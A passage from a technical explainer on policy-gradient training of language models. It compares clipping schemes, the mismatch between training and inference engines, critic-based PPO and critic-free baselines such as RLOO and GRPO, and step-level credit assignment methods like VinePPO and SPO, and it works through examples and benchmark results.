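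That rule wastes some data because it discards every token in a response that moves too far on average, including tokens whose probabilities barely changed. It can also miss large local changes. If half the ratios are 1.1 and the other half are 1/1.1, the geometric mean is exactly 1 and GSPO clips nothing. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* raises both objections, and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that such tight clipping may slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) tries segments of a response as an intermediate unit, with boundaries based on the model's uncertainty. GSPO is still used, for example in *ACLArena* (2026) for every stage of training an agent on a sequence of tasks.

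### When the training and inference engines disagree

Even the first update is rarely strictly on-policy, because most systems generate responses with an inference engine and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Like the batch effects described earlier, rounding differences between the two engines produce slightly different policies from the same weights. An importance ratio can correct for this if the inference engine returns the probabilities it used.

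Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, divide the token ratio into two factors. With $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the policy in the inference engine and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the same weights in the training engine,

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{engine mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

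This paper, published five months after GSPO by the same Qwen team, justifies token-level training, which the GSPO paper had treated as unjustified. If each ratio is $1+\delta_t$ with a tiny $\delta_t$, the product is approximately $1+\sum_t\delta_t$, and the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the true objective. Even small differences at each token can make this approximation inaccurate if they accumulate in the same direction. For the 5,000-token response, it gives 6, while the product is 148.

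Mixture-of-experts models make the mismatch worse. They use only a few of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token, and a tiny numerical difference can change which experts are used. Updates can change the selection too. In the GSPO experiments, a single update changed about 10% of the experts active for a given response. Routing Replay records the earlier choice of experts and reuses it during training. This steadies the ratios, but the policy it trains differs slightly from the one that selects experts without replay.

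The Qwen team tested these remedies on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. When each batch was used for only one update, the plain policy gradient with importance weights was the most stable method. With several updates per batch, stable training required both clipping and Routing Replay.

The mismatch also makes it unclear which policy an update should improve. Han and Hu point out that the surrogate's guarantee compares the new training policy with the old inference policy. If the old inference policy was worse than the old training policy, an update can satisfy the guarantee and still leave the training policy worse than before. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) instead measures improvement in the inference policy, the one developers deploy.

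*Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) subtracts the absolute difference between the two engines' probabilities from each token's advantage. This adds a second training objective, favoring tokens on which the engines agree, that can compete with getting the answer right. Han and Hu recommend reducing the mismatch at its source by matching the engines' kernels and numerical precision, which avoids that conflict.

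### Whether token-level rewards need fewer samples

All these methods can work with one score per response. Researchers disagree about whether scoring each token or step would reduce the number of samples needed.

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a learner can find the best response in far fewer tries if it sees a reward for every token instead of only the total. Let $K$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $H$ the length of every response. The learner submits one complete response at a time. In the paper's model, the reward for a token is the logarithm of its probability under an ideal language model $\pi^*$, and the best response has probability at least $K^{-\xi}$ for some $\xi$ that is usually much smaller than $H$. A learner that sees only the total reward may have to try all $K^H$ responses, whereas $K^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$ are enough if it sees every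 token's reward.

In the proof, the learner adds up the token rewards to find the ideal model's probability for each prefix, which never rises as the text grows. Once this probability is below $K^{-\xi}$, no continuation can be the best response, so the learner can prune the prefix. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, responses of length 20 and $\xi = 3$, the learner needs at most $10^4$ attempts instead of $10^{20}$.

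The saving comes from the information in these particular rewards. The probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all its completions, so each reward in the proof contains information about text that the learner has not yet tried. Revealing a terminal reward one token at a time would add no information.

Nobody supplies such token rewards in ordinary preference training. In their practical algorithm, Zhong and colleagues compute them from a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of complete responses. With Llama-3-8B, the algorithm achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 27.0% on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, compared with 19.5% for PPO. This is good evidence for the algorithm, but the theorem does not explain the improvement, since the human feedback still covered only whole responses.

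Distillation is closer to the theorem's assumptions. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards each token by comparing its probability under a stronger teacher model with its probability under the student, so every token provides new information. Unmodified, this reward falls toward minus infinity when the teacher assigns a token almost no probability, which makes training unstable. The paper bounds the reward from below by mixing the student's probabilities into the teacher's.

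Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They compare process supervision, which scores every step, with outcome supervision, which reveals only the total. The learner has a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ collected by one policy, and a known set of candidate reward functions $\mathcal{R}$ that includes the true one. It chooses the candidate whose totals best fit the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting error in the estimated average reward of any policy $\pi$ is at most of order

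$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}.$$

Here $C$ measures coverage, as the largest factor by which $\pi$ reaches any state-action pair more often than the policy that collected the data. Methods that use process supervision also depend on $C$, so outcome supervision introduces at most some extra powers of $H$.

Errors in a reward estimate can cancel in the total, for example when the estimate is too high early on and too low later. The proof rules this out when many histories pass through the same state, because errors that cancel for one combination of past and future would show up in another. In the token-level MDP, each prefix has only one history. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then essentially becomes the largest ratio for a whole response, the same product that reached 148 above.

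The extra powers of $H$ also matter. With 5,000 tokens, $C = 148$ and a target error of 0.1, the bound is about $10^{15}$ responses, even ignoring constants and the logarithm. This is only an upper bound, so far fewer may be enough in practice, but it offers little reassurance about real training runs.

The two results do not conflict. If the data come from choosing tokens uniformly at random, $C$ for a policy that always writes the best response is $K^H$, the same number that Zhong and colleagues obtain for blind search. Process supervision with ordinary step rewards would have the same $C$. Zhong and colleagues' learner avoids it by choosing which responses to try and by receiving rewards that describe whole branches. A good starting model also removes most of the gap. If it writes the best response with probability $K^{-\xi}$, about $K^{\xi}$ samples will usually include that response,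 and one score per response is enough to identify it.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to a learner that collects its own data. It measures difficulty by coverability, the smallest $C$ that any single data distribution could achieve for all the policies under consideration. When coverability is bounded, outcome supervision needs only about $H$ times as many samples as process supervision. But if the policies for generating text are unrestricted, coverability is $K^H$, the number of possible responses.

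Determinism simplifies the algorithm. Action values no longer need averaging over next states, so at every step the learner can subtract the next state's optimal value from the optimal value of the action taken, and these differences add up to exactly the total reward. The learner can therefore fit its value estimates directly to final scores, without a separate reward model. This saves computation but not data, since the simpler algorithm's bound is larger by a factor of $H$.

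Chen and colleagues also construct two-step problems where outcome supervision is exponentially worse, even though the learner knows the transition probabilities in advance. With $d$ unknown reward parameters, the number of episodes needed grows roughly as $d^2$ under process supervision and exponentially in $d$ under outcome supervision. Knowing exactly how actions change the state does not help the learner work out which step earned the reward.

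## Deciding whether to train a critic

A critic is a network that estimates the value of every prefix, and these values are used to estimate how much each token contributed to the final score. PPO, the usual algorithm in early preference training, trains a critic alongside the policy. From 2023 onward, several methods dropped the critic and computed their baseline from other responses to the same prompt. The determinism of text generation was part of the case for these methods, but it is a weaker reason to drop the critic than it appears.

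### How PPO uses a critic

The critic is usually a language model whose output layer produces one number instead of token probabilities. It learns to predict the score of the finished response from each prefix. Training a critic takes a lot of memory. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) counts up to four large models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the preference model and the critic.

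PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, puts the critic's estimates into the clipped objective described earlier. It gets its advantages from generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the difference between neighbouring predictions:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $V$ is the critic's prediction, which is set to zero after the response ends, and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ and a reward only at the end of the response, setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves only the first difference in the sum, so the advantage of any token before the last is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum telescopes to $R(x,y) - V(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

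In the two-token example, suppose the critic is perfect and the policy starts with B. At $\lambda = 0$ the first token's advantage estimate is always $0.2 - 0.38 = -0.18$, which is its exact advantage. At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is +0.62 if the second token is B and −0.38 if it is A. These estimates average to −0.18, but a single sample can be far off and even have the wrong sign.

Determinism removes a source of noise from the $\lambda = 0$ estimate. The current prefix and the chosen token determine the next prefix, so a perfect critic gives the exact advantage every time. In a random environment, $\delta_t$ is noisy even with a perfect critic, because it also depends on which state happens to come next.

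It does much less for the $\lambda = 1$ estimate. With exact values,

$$R(x,y) - V(s_t) = \sum_{k\ge t} A(s_k,a_k),$$

so the estimate for one token also contains the advantages of all the tokens after it. The score in the two-token example has variance $0.38 \times 0.62 \approx 0.236$, and the choice of second token accounts for 91% of it. None of that comes from the environment. A score of 0 or 1 with success probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$ whatever the source of the randomness, so a prompt that the policy solves half the time is as noisy as a coin flip.

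The discount $\gamma$ changes the goal of training. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct answer that arrives after 1,000 tokens is worth only 0.37, so training favors short answers. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much the estimate relies on the critic, without changing the goal. At the common setting of 0.95, a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of $0.95^{1000} \approx 5\times10^{-23}$, and nearly all of the estimate comes from the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. This does no harm if the critic is accurate, because those predictions already reflect the chance of success, but a bad critic leaves the early tokens with almost no information from the actual score.

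### Baselines from other responses

The simplest replacement for a critic is to sample $G$ responses to each prompt and compare their scores. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient, with the final score as the weight on every token. Its leave-one-out version, RLOO, subtracts the average score of the other responses:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} R_j.$$

ReMax, which Ziniu Li, Tian Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates one extra response $\bar y$ by always picking the most likely token, and subtracts its score:

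$$\hat A^{\text{ReMax}} = R(x,y) - R(x,\bar y).$$

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

All three give every token in a response the same advantage. Here are the results for a group of eight responses, three of them correct:

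| Baseline | Each correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean, no division | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| RLOO | +0.714 | −0.429 |
| GRPO | +1.291 | −0.775 |
| ReMax, if the most-likely-token response is wrong | +1 | 0 |
| ReMax, if it is correct | 0 | −1 |

The group mean includes the response's own score, so it is not strictly a valid baseline. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with $G$ responses in the group, this only shrinks the average gradient to $(G-1)/G$ of its true size. For eight responses that is 7/8, the ratio of 0.625 to 0.714, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it.

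*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that the group mean estimates the value at the prompt and is a biased estimate of the value at every later prefix. This is true, but it does not bias the gradient, because the leave-one-out average is still independent of the token drawn at each prefix. It does make the gradient noisier. In the two-token example, the baseline after a first B is 0.38, while the value of that prefix is only 0.2. This error grows in long responses whose expected reward changes along the way.

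For a fixed number of responses per update, larger groups give better baselines but leave room for fewer prompts. Gong and colleagues work out the best compromise for RLOO. With $B$ prompts, the mean squared error of the gradient is

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)},$$

where $c_1$ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts and $c_2$ and $c_3$ measure the noise within a prompt. With $BG$ fixed, the best group size is $G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, so eight is right only if $c_3$ is 49 times $c_1$. The ratio changes between datasets and during training, and they re-estimate it from pilot samples about every 50 updates.

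### GRPO's two divisions

The original GRPO also divides each response's loss by the response's length. Neither this division nor the division by the standard deviation follows from the policy gradient. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a 2025 variant, removes both.

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as $\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{N}(1-\tfrac{k}{N})}$ for a group of $N$ responses with $k$ correct. With one correct response in eight, the standard deviation is 0.33, and dividing by it raises the correct response's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. In an evenly split group it is 0.5, and each correct response's advantage rises from 0.5 to 1. The evenly split group still has the larger total. Its absolute advantages add up to 8, compared with 5.3 in the lopsided group, though the division reduces the ratio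 between them from 2.3 (4 to 1.75) to 1.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that GRPO gives the most weight to prompts whose responses are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong, which is true of the single odd response but not of the group as a whole.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites the result that, for large groups and ignoring clipping, GRPO is RLOO with $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ in place of the success rate $p$. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%. This is a bias if the goal is the average score, but a developer who cares most about hard problems might want it.

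Discarding groups whose scores are all the same introduces a further distortion. If the success rate is 5%, only about a third of groups of eight contain a correct response, and the average score in those groups is about 15%, so their correct responses look less exceptional than they are. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it. The bias matters less for plain RLOO than the title suggests. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient, so skipping them leaves its average direction unchanged.

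Dividing a response's loss by its length gives a model an incentive to make wrong answers longer. The older loss, as written out in *VAPO* (2025), first averages over the tokens in each response and then over responses, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. Dividing every response by the same constant fixes this. *VAPO* divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 60% to 53% when the older loss was used instead. Dr. GRPO drops the length from the denominator. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, this increases the loss by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 30,000, so settings such as the gradient-clipping threshold may need rechecking.

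### Do the reasons for dropping the critic hold up?

ReMax based its case against training a critic on three properties of preference training: generating another response takes little compute, transitions are deterministic, and the reward is for the complete response. Ahmadian and colleagues added a fourth, that training starts from a strong model.

Because the transitions are deterministic, the whole response can count as one action, but this doesn't show that values for partial responses are useless. If anything, determinism makes an accurate critic more useful, because its one-step differences then give each token's advantage exactly.

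A terminal reward alone does not determine whether to train a critic, because values change along a response even when the reward comes only at the end. In the two-token example, the value for the response BB starts at 0.38 and falls to 0.2 after the first B, and the finished response scores 1. A terminal reward does make the critic hard to train, because every prefix of a response has the same target. If a response makes a mistake but recovers and ends up correct, the target is 1 even at the mistake, and only many other samples can correct that.

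Resampling takes little compute, which is a much better reason than determinism to skip the critic. Sampling eight responses gives an estimate of the value at the prompt with a standard error of at most 0.18, without an extra network. This requires being able to return to the starting state, but not determinism, so it would work equally well with a tool whose output is random.

The effect of a strong starting model depends on the task. Earlier researchers had found REINFORCE too noisy for text, but Ahmadian and colleagues point out that those experiments began with weak models. A pretrained model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, which they expect to keep the gradients from being too noisy. They tested this on summaries and chat responses with models of about 7 billion parameters. Reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0. The table gives the percentage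 of each model's responses that GPT-4 preferred to reference responses.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Chat, Pythia | Chat, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Learned baseline, $\lambda = 1$, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The gap between RLOO and PPO is weaker evidence against critics than it looks. PPO's chat responses with Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so that run had probably gone wrong. The two middle rows are a fairer comparison. The critic, used only as a baseline, did no better than a running average of past rewards, even though it requires an extra network. However, these responses were short, with a context limit of 512 tokens in the earlier training stages.

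### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

PPO has failed in training reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with a limit of 8,000 tokens. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 5.6% with PPO and 35.8% with GRPO. With PPO, its responses became short and it stopped reasoning its way to an answer.

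They found two causes. The first is that developers often start the critic from a preference model, which learned to score finished responses and gives unfinished ones low scores. The critic's predictions therefore rise as the text grows, whatever its quality, so early tokens appear to improve the response. Training then favours early tokens over later ones, and responses shrink. The second cause is setting $\lambda = 0.95$ in the critic's training targets, which passes so little of the final score back to early prefixes that the critic mostly fits its own earlier predictions.

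Their repair, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on responses from a frozen policy, then trains it on the actual final score ($\lambda = 1$) while keeping a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. This reached 41.9%. With the repaired critic, they varied the policy's $\lambda$:

| Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite. Transitions are deterministic in both experiments, so determinism cannot explain why $\lambda = 1$ was best on the short responses. In a long response, the policy's later choices can add much more noise, which a decent critic reduces.

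When $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in the critic can bias the policy gradient, because the advantage estimate includes the critic's predictions for later prefixes, which depend on the chosen token. A critic that overrates the prefix B will push the policy toward B. The VC-PPO paper goes too far in concluding that any value function leaves the gradient unbiased, since its derivation removes only the baseline term $V(s_t)$.

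*VAPO*, from the same group at ByteDance, reached 60% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50% for DAPO, a strong critic-free variant of GRPO, and 5% for plain PPO. It scored 11% without critic pretraining and 33% without the separate $\lambda$. But VAPO combines seven changes, and some have nothing to do with critics, such as an extra imitation loss on correct responses. Removing any one of these unrelated changes lowered the score by 5 to 14 points, so the lead over DAPO can't all be credited to the critic.

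*VAPO* also adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the response length $l$, with $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$. This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. In both cases, the reward has a weight of only about $2\times10^{-9}$ at the first token. The stretch of text over which the critic's predictions matter grows with the response, at about a twentieth of its length. The method works because the critic is good, since almost none of the reward reaches the early tokens directly.

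### New designs in 2026

A critic can avoid collapse without learning anything about individual prefixes. *Hista and Numca* (May 2026) tested for this by comparing a PPO critic's predictions with the average score of 20 continuations from each of about 5,000 prefixes. On problems it had not trained on, the critic had an average error of 0.161, while using the group average for every prefix gave 0.164. The critic's predictions clustered tightly around that average, which GRPO computes without training a critic.

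*Hista and Numca* proposes two estimators that need no critic network. Numca, for mathematics, averages the final scores of responses that have produced the same set of numbers so far. Hista compares the policy's internal activations at different prefixes and averages the scores of the closest matches. On general mathematics problems, Hista's error was 0.145, compared with 0.160 for sampling two fresh continuations from every prefix, 0.187 for a PPO critic that had already trained on the problems, and 0.208 for the group average.

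The gains in training were modest. Adding Hista to DAPO raised average benchmark scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points on five sizes of Qwen2.5, and the change on Qwen3 ranged from −0.4 to +2.3 points. A weakness of Numca is that it includes a response's own score in the average. If no other response has produced the same numbers, the estimate equals that score and the advantage is zero. This will happen more often with longer responses because they contain more numbers.

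*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can at least predict if value rises or falls over the course of a response. It measured the actual changes using 128 continuations at each of nine points in a response. A standard PPO critic predicted the direction correctly 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than guessing.

Their alternative uses an identity that follows from Bayes' rule. If the score is 0 or 1,

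$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t, R=0)},$$

where $\operatorname{logit} V = \log\frac{V}{1-V}$. In the two-token example, 21% of successful responses start with B and 52% of failures do. The log of that ratio is −0.90, which is exactly the change in log-odds from a value of 0.38 to 0.2. Determinism keeps the formula simple, because the token is the only new information in the next state. A tool's random reply would need a term of its own.

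TPPO's critic therefore outputs one increment per token and adds them up to get the log-odds of success. It trains on the same final scores as before and needs no extra responses. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after training with eight responses per prompt. SPPO is a version of PPO that treats the whole response as one action.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
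|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| VAPO | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| SPPO | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| TPPO | 41.6% | 45.9% |

These gains are large, but their source is less clear. With the policy frozen and both critics trained on the same loss, TPPO's design predicted the direction of change 52.7% of the time and the standard one 50.7%. It is hard to see how a two-point difference there produces an eight-point gain in accuracy. Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO gets the sign of the advantage right 15 to 20 points more often than PPO at $\lambda = 1$. But at that setting the advantage is $R - V$, and unless a later step normalises it, any critic whose output stays between 0 and 1 gets that sign right. Some of the improvement may therefore come from bounding the output. A standard critic with a bounded output and the new loss beat plain PPO but trailed TPPO, so the running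 sum seems to contribute something too. VAPO's results are another reason for caution, since it led by ten points in its developers' tests but trailed plain PPO here on the smaller model.

The in-context critic, from November 2026, is a language model that predicts the chance of success from the prefix and other scored responses to the same prompt. From those responses, it can infer what a correct answer looks like and where the policy tends to go wrong. In the middle third of a response, the hardest part to predict, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.29 for a critic without the extra responses. Each doubling of the number of responses reduces the prediction loss by about 10%.

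Once the prefix is fixed, a critic's extra input must not depend on the token being evaluated. Other responses meet this condition. When *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* instead gave a critic the finished response and its score, the critic copied the score, so its training error fell to zero and its predictions stopped distinguishing between tokens.

The experiment also shows when a better critic pays off. These are the accuracies on the 2025 AIME after brief training of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where GRPO reached 18.96%:

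| Critic | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.29% | 11.46% |
| In-context | 16.56% | 29.27% |

At 0.99 the better critic made no real difference, because the final score dominated the estimate. At 0 the update relied entirely on the critic. This ruined training with the standard critic but gave by far the best result with the in-context critic. This is the clearest evidence so far that exact one-step differences, which determinism makes possible in principle, can be useful in practice.

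The comparison with GRPO somewhat favors the method. Every method trained on 1,024 new responses, but the critic also had access to other scored responses for the same prompts and had already trained on a large dataset with 32 responses per prompt. The critic stayed fixed while the policy trained only briefly. Nobody has yet shown that the critic stays accurate as the policy changes over a long run, and long reasoning makes the critic's input very large.

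### Which to choose

RLOO is the sensible default for short responses, or for any task where there is enough compute to sample eight responses per prompt and some of them succeed. It needs no extra network and doesn't change the objective. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is worth adding only if harder prompts are meant to count for more, and its division by response length is best left out.

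A critic is attractive when a second attempt at the same prompt is impractical or impossible, because a group baseline needs several responses to average. With only one response per prompt, TPPO was still 7.5 points ahead of PPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. A critic is also attractive when the outcome of a long response depends on a few decisions, or when the policy nearly always solves the prompt. At a 95% success rate, two thirds of groups of eight are all correct and provide no learning signal for RLOO, while a good critic can still distinguish a lucky recovery from sound reasoning.

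In either case, the critic should pass a test before it influences the policy. The test starts by pretraining the critic on final scores with the policy frozen. Its predictions are then compared with values estimated by sampling several continuations from each of a few hundred prefixes, taken from prompts it has not seen. VinePPO uses such continuations in place of a critic throughout training, but a one-off check takes little compute. If the critic's error is no lower than that of the group average, the critic is not worth using. If its error is lower but it still can't predict whether the value rises or falls as the text is extended, it should be used as a baseline with $\lambda$ at or very near 1. A lower $\lambda$ is worth trying only once the critic predicts those changes clearly better than chance. The check needs repeating as the policy changes.

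## Assigning credit to tokens within a response

Sampled continuations can replace a critic as well as check it. The trainer uses them to estimate the model's chance of success just before and just after a token, and credits the token with the difference. In plain text generation, nothing else happens between these two points, so the token accounts for the whole change in that chance. The drawback is that this can take many samples.

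### Advantages as changes in value

Since a token's action value is the value of the prefix it creates, its advantage is the change in value:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

For the last token, $V(s_{t+1})$ is the score of the finished response. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) note in *VinePPO* that this formula depends on deterministic transitions. If a tool or user replied between the two prefixes, the change in value would also include the effect of randomness in that reply.

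Adding up the changes over a whole response cancels every value except the first and the last:

$$R(x,y) = V(s_0) + \sum_t A(s_t,a_t).$$

In the two-token example, the response BB starts at 0.38, loses 0.18 with the first B and gains 0.80 with the second, for a total of $0.38 - 0.18 + 0.80 = 1$. For AB the total is $0.38 + 0.12 - 0.50 = 0$.

The variance of the score splits up in the same way. At any prefix the advantages average to zero, so a token's advantage is uncorrelated with the advantages before it, and

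$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[A(s_t,a_t)^2\big].$$

The score's variance in the example is 0.2356. The first token contributes $0.6 \times 0.12^2 + 0.4 \times 0.18^2 = 0.0216$ of this, and the second contributes the remaining $0.6 \times 0.5^2 + 0.4\,(0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2) = 0.2140$.

This limits how many tokens can matter. The variance of a score of 0 or 1 is at most 0.25, however long the response. On average, a response to a given prompt therefore contains at most 100 tokens whose advantage is 0.05 or more in either direction, because $100 \times 0.05^2 = 0.25$. In a response of 10,000 tokens, that is 1%. Kazemnejad and colleagues found a similar pattern in answers to competition mathematics problems, where most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success.

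### VinePPO

Replacing $V$ with a learned critic's predictions takes little compute, but as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) notes, the resulting one-step estimates are biased. VinePPO samples the values instead. One update works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each of 64 problems.
2. A script divides every response into steps. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it splits at line breaks. For the harder MATH dataset it also splits at punctuation outside formulas, and it divides steps longer than 100 characters again, for example at an equals sign.
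3. At the start of each step, the policy writes $K = 9$ new continuations. Their average score is the estimated value of that prefix.
4. The advantage of a step is the next estimate minus the current one, with the actual score used at the end. Every token in the step receives this advantage.
5. PPO's clipped objective updates the policy on the original responses. The trainer throws the continuations away.

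Before clipping, the gradient is correct on average, even with $K = 1$. The estimate after a step has the right average, and the error in the estimate before the step acts like a noisy baseline because it doesn't depend on the tokens in that step. Sharing one advantage among all the tokens in a step adds noise but no bias, because when each token is sampled, the advantages of earlier tokens are already fixed and those of later tokens average to zero.

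A response with ten equal steps needs 90 continuations, which together contain about 50 times as many tokens as the response. Inference engines can generate many continuations in parallel, so the increase in running time was much smaller. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured this increase on MATH and also recorded how soon VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy.

| Model | PPO, seconds per update | VinePPO, seconds per update | Reduction in updates | Reduction in time |
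|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent with each other. Those for the smaller model are inconsistent unless the early updates were much faster than average, because one-ninth as many updates, each taking 4.75 times as long, would cut training time by a factor of 1.9. VinePPO was ahead on both models. On the smaller model, accuracy also rose as the number of continuations, $K$, increased from 1 to 3 to 9, and training with $K = 9$ reached a given accuracy sooner despite its slower updates.

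Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the improvement to better value estimates, which they call the only difference between the two runs. But their PPO run set $\lambda = 1$ and used the critic only as a baseline, while VinePPO takes the difference between the values of neighbouring states, which removes the noise from all later steps. The experiment therefore changed both the values and how the update used them. The comparison with GRPO and RLOO is even less informative, because it matched the number of training responses but did not count the compute used to generate the continuations.

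The VinePPO paper checked accuracy by estimating the true value of each prefix from 256 continuations. VinePPO's own estimates, which used nine continuations, fell within 0.05 of this reference 70% to 90% of the time, compared with at most 65% for the PPO critic. Such high percentages were possible only because most prefixes in these responses had values close to 0 or 1. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest estimates that nine continuations can give are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05.

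### Longer segments and shared branches

The computation VinePPO needs grows roughly with the square of the response length, because a longer response has more steps and each continuation is longer too. A 10,000-token response with 100 steps would need 900 continuations averaging about 5,000 tokens. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, left VinePPO out of their long-reasoning comparison because they considered it impractical there. Their method, SPO, estimates values at fewer places in the response.

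For short responses, SPO puts the boundaries where the model was unsure, because the magnitude of a token's advantage can't exceed one minus the token's probability. If the model chose a token with probability 0.99, the magnitude is at most 0.01. SPO-chain counts the tokens with a probability below a threshold and starts a new segment after every five of them. It samples nine continuations at each boundary and applies the segment's advantage only to the low-probability tokens.

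On GSM8K with RhoMath 1.1B, SPO reached 56.7%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. Much of that gap can be closed without measuring values, because GRPO rose to 53.6% when Guo and colleagues trained it, like SPO, only on low-probability tokens. Without that restriction, SPO scored 55.0%. Segments of 100 did much worse than segments of five, but segments of two uncertain tokens did only slightly better, so measuring values at every token seems to offer little gain.

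For longer reasoning, SPO-tree reuses the continuations as training data. The policy generates six opening segments, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, for 216 complete responses. A segment's value is the average score of all the responses that pass through it, so an opening segment's value averages 36 scores and a middle segment's averages six. A segment's advantage is its value minus the average value of the segments with the same parent.

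Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH with a limit of 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems at different length limits.

| Limit during testing | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's advantage over GRPO nearly disappears when the token limit is high enough for the model to finish its response. Training with SPO-tree mostly taught the model to use fewer tokens on problems it could already solve, which is useful, rather than to solve harder ones.

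Training on a tree also requires careful weighting. If three continuations share a prefix, a plain sum over the tree counts the prefix once and the text after the branch three times. Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) prove in *OPTS-TTPO* that dividing the weight equally among the branches at each split restores the correct average gradient, as long as the decision to branch doesn't depend on how the continuations turn out. In their test on a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model, adding 15 continuations raised the plain sum's relative bias from 0.13 to 0.49, while the weighted version's stayed between 0.12 and 0.13. SPO-tree's loss has no such weights, so its 216 final segments count for far more than its six opening ones.

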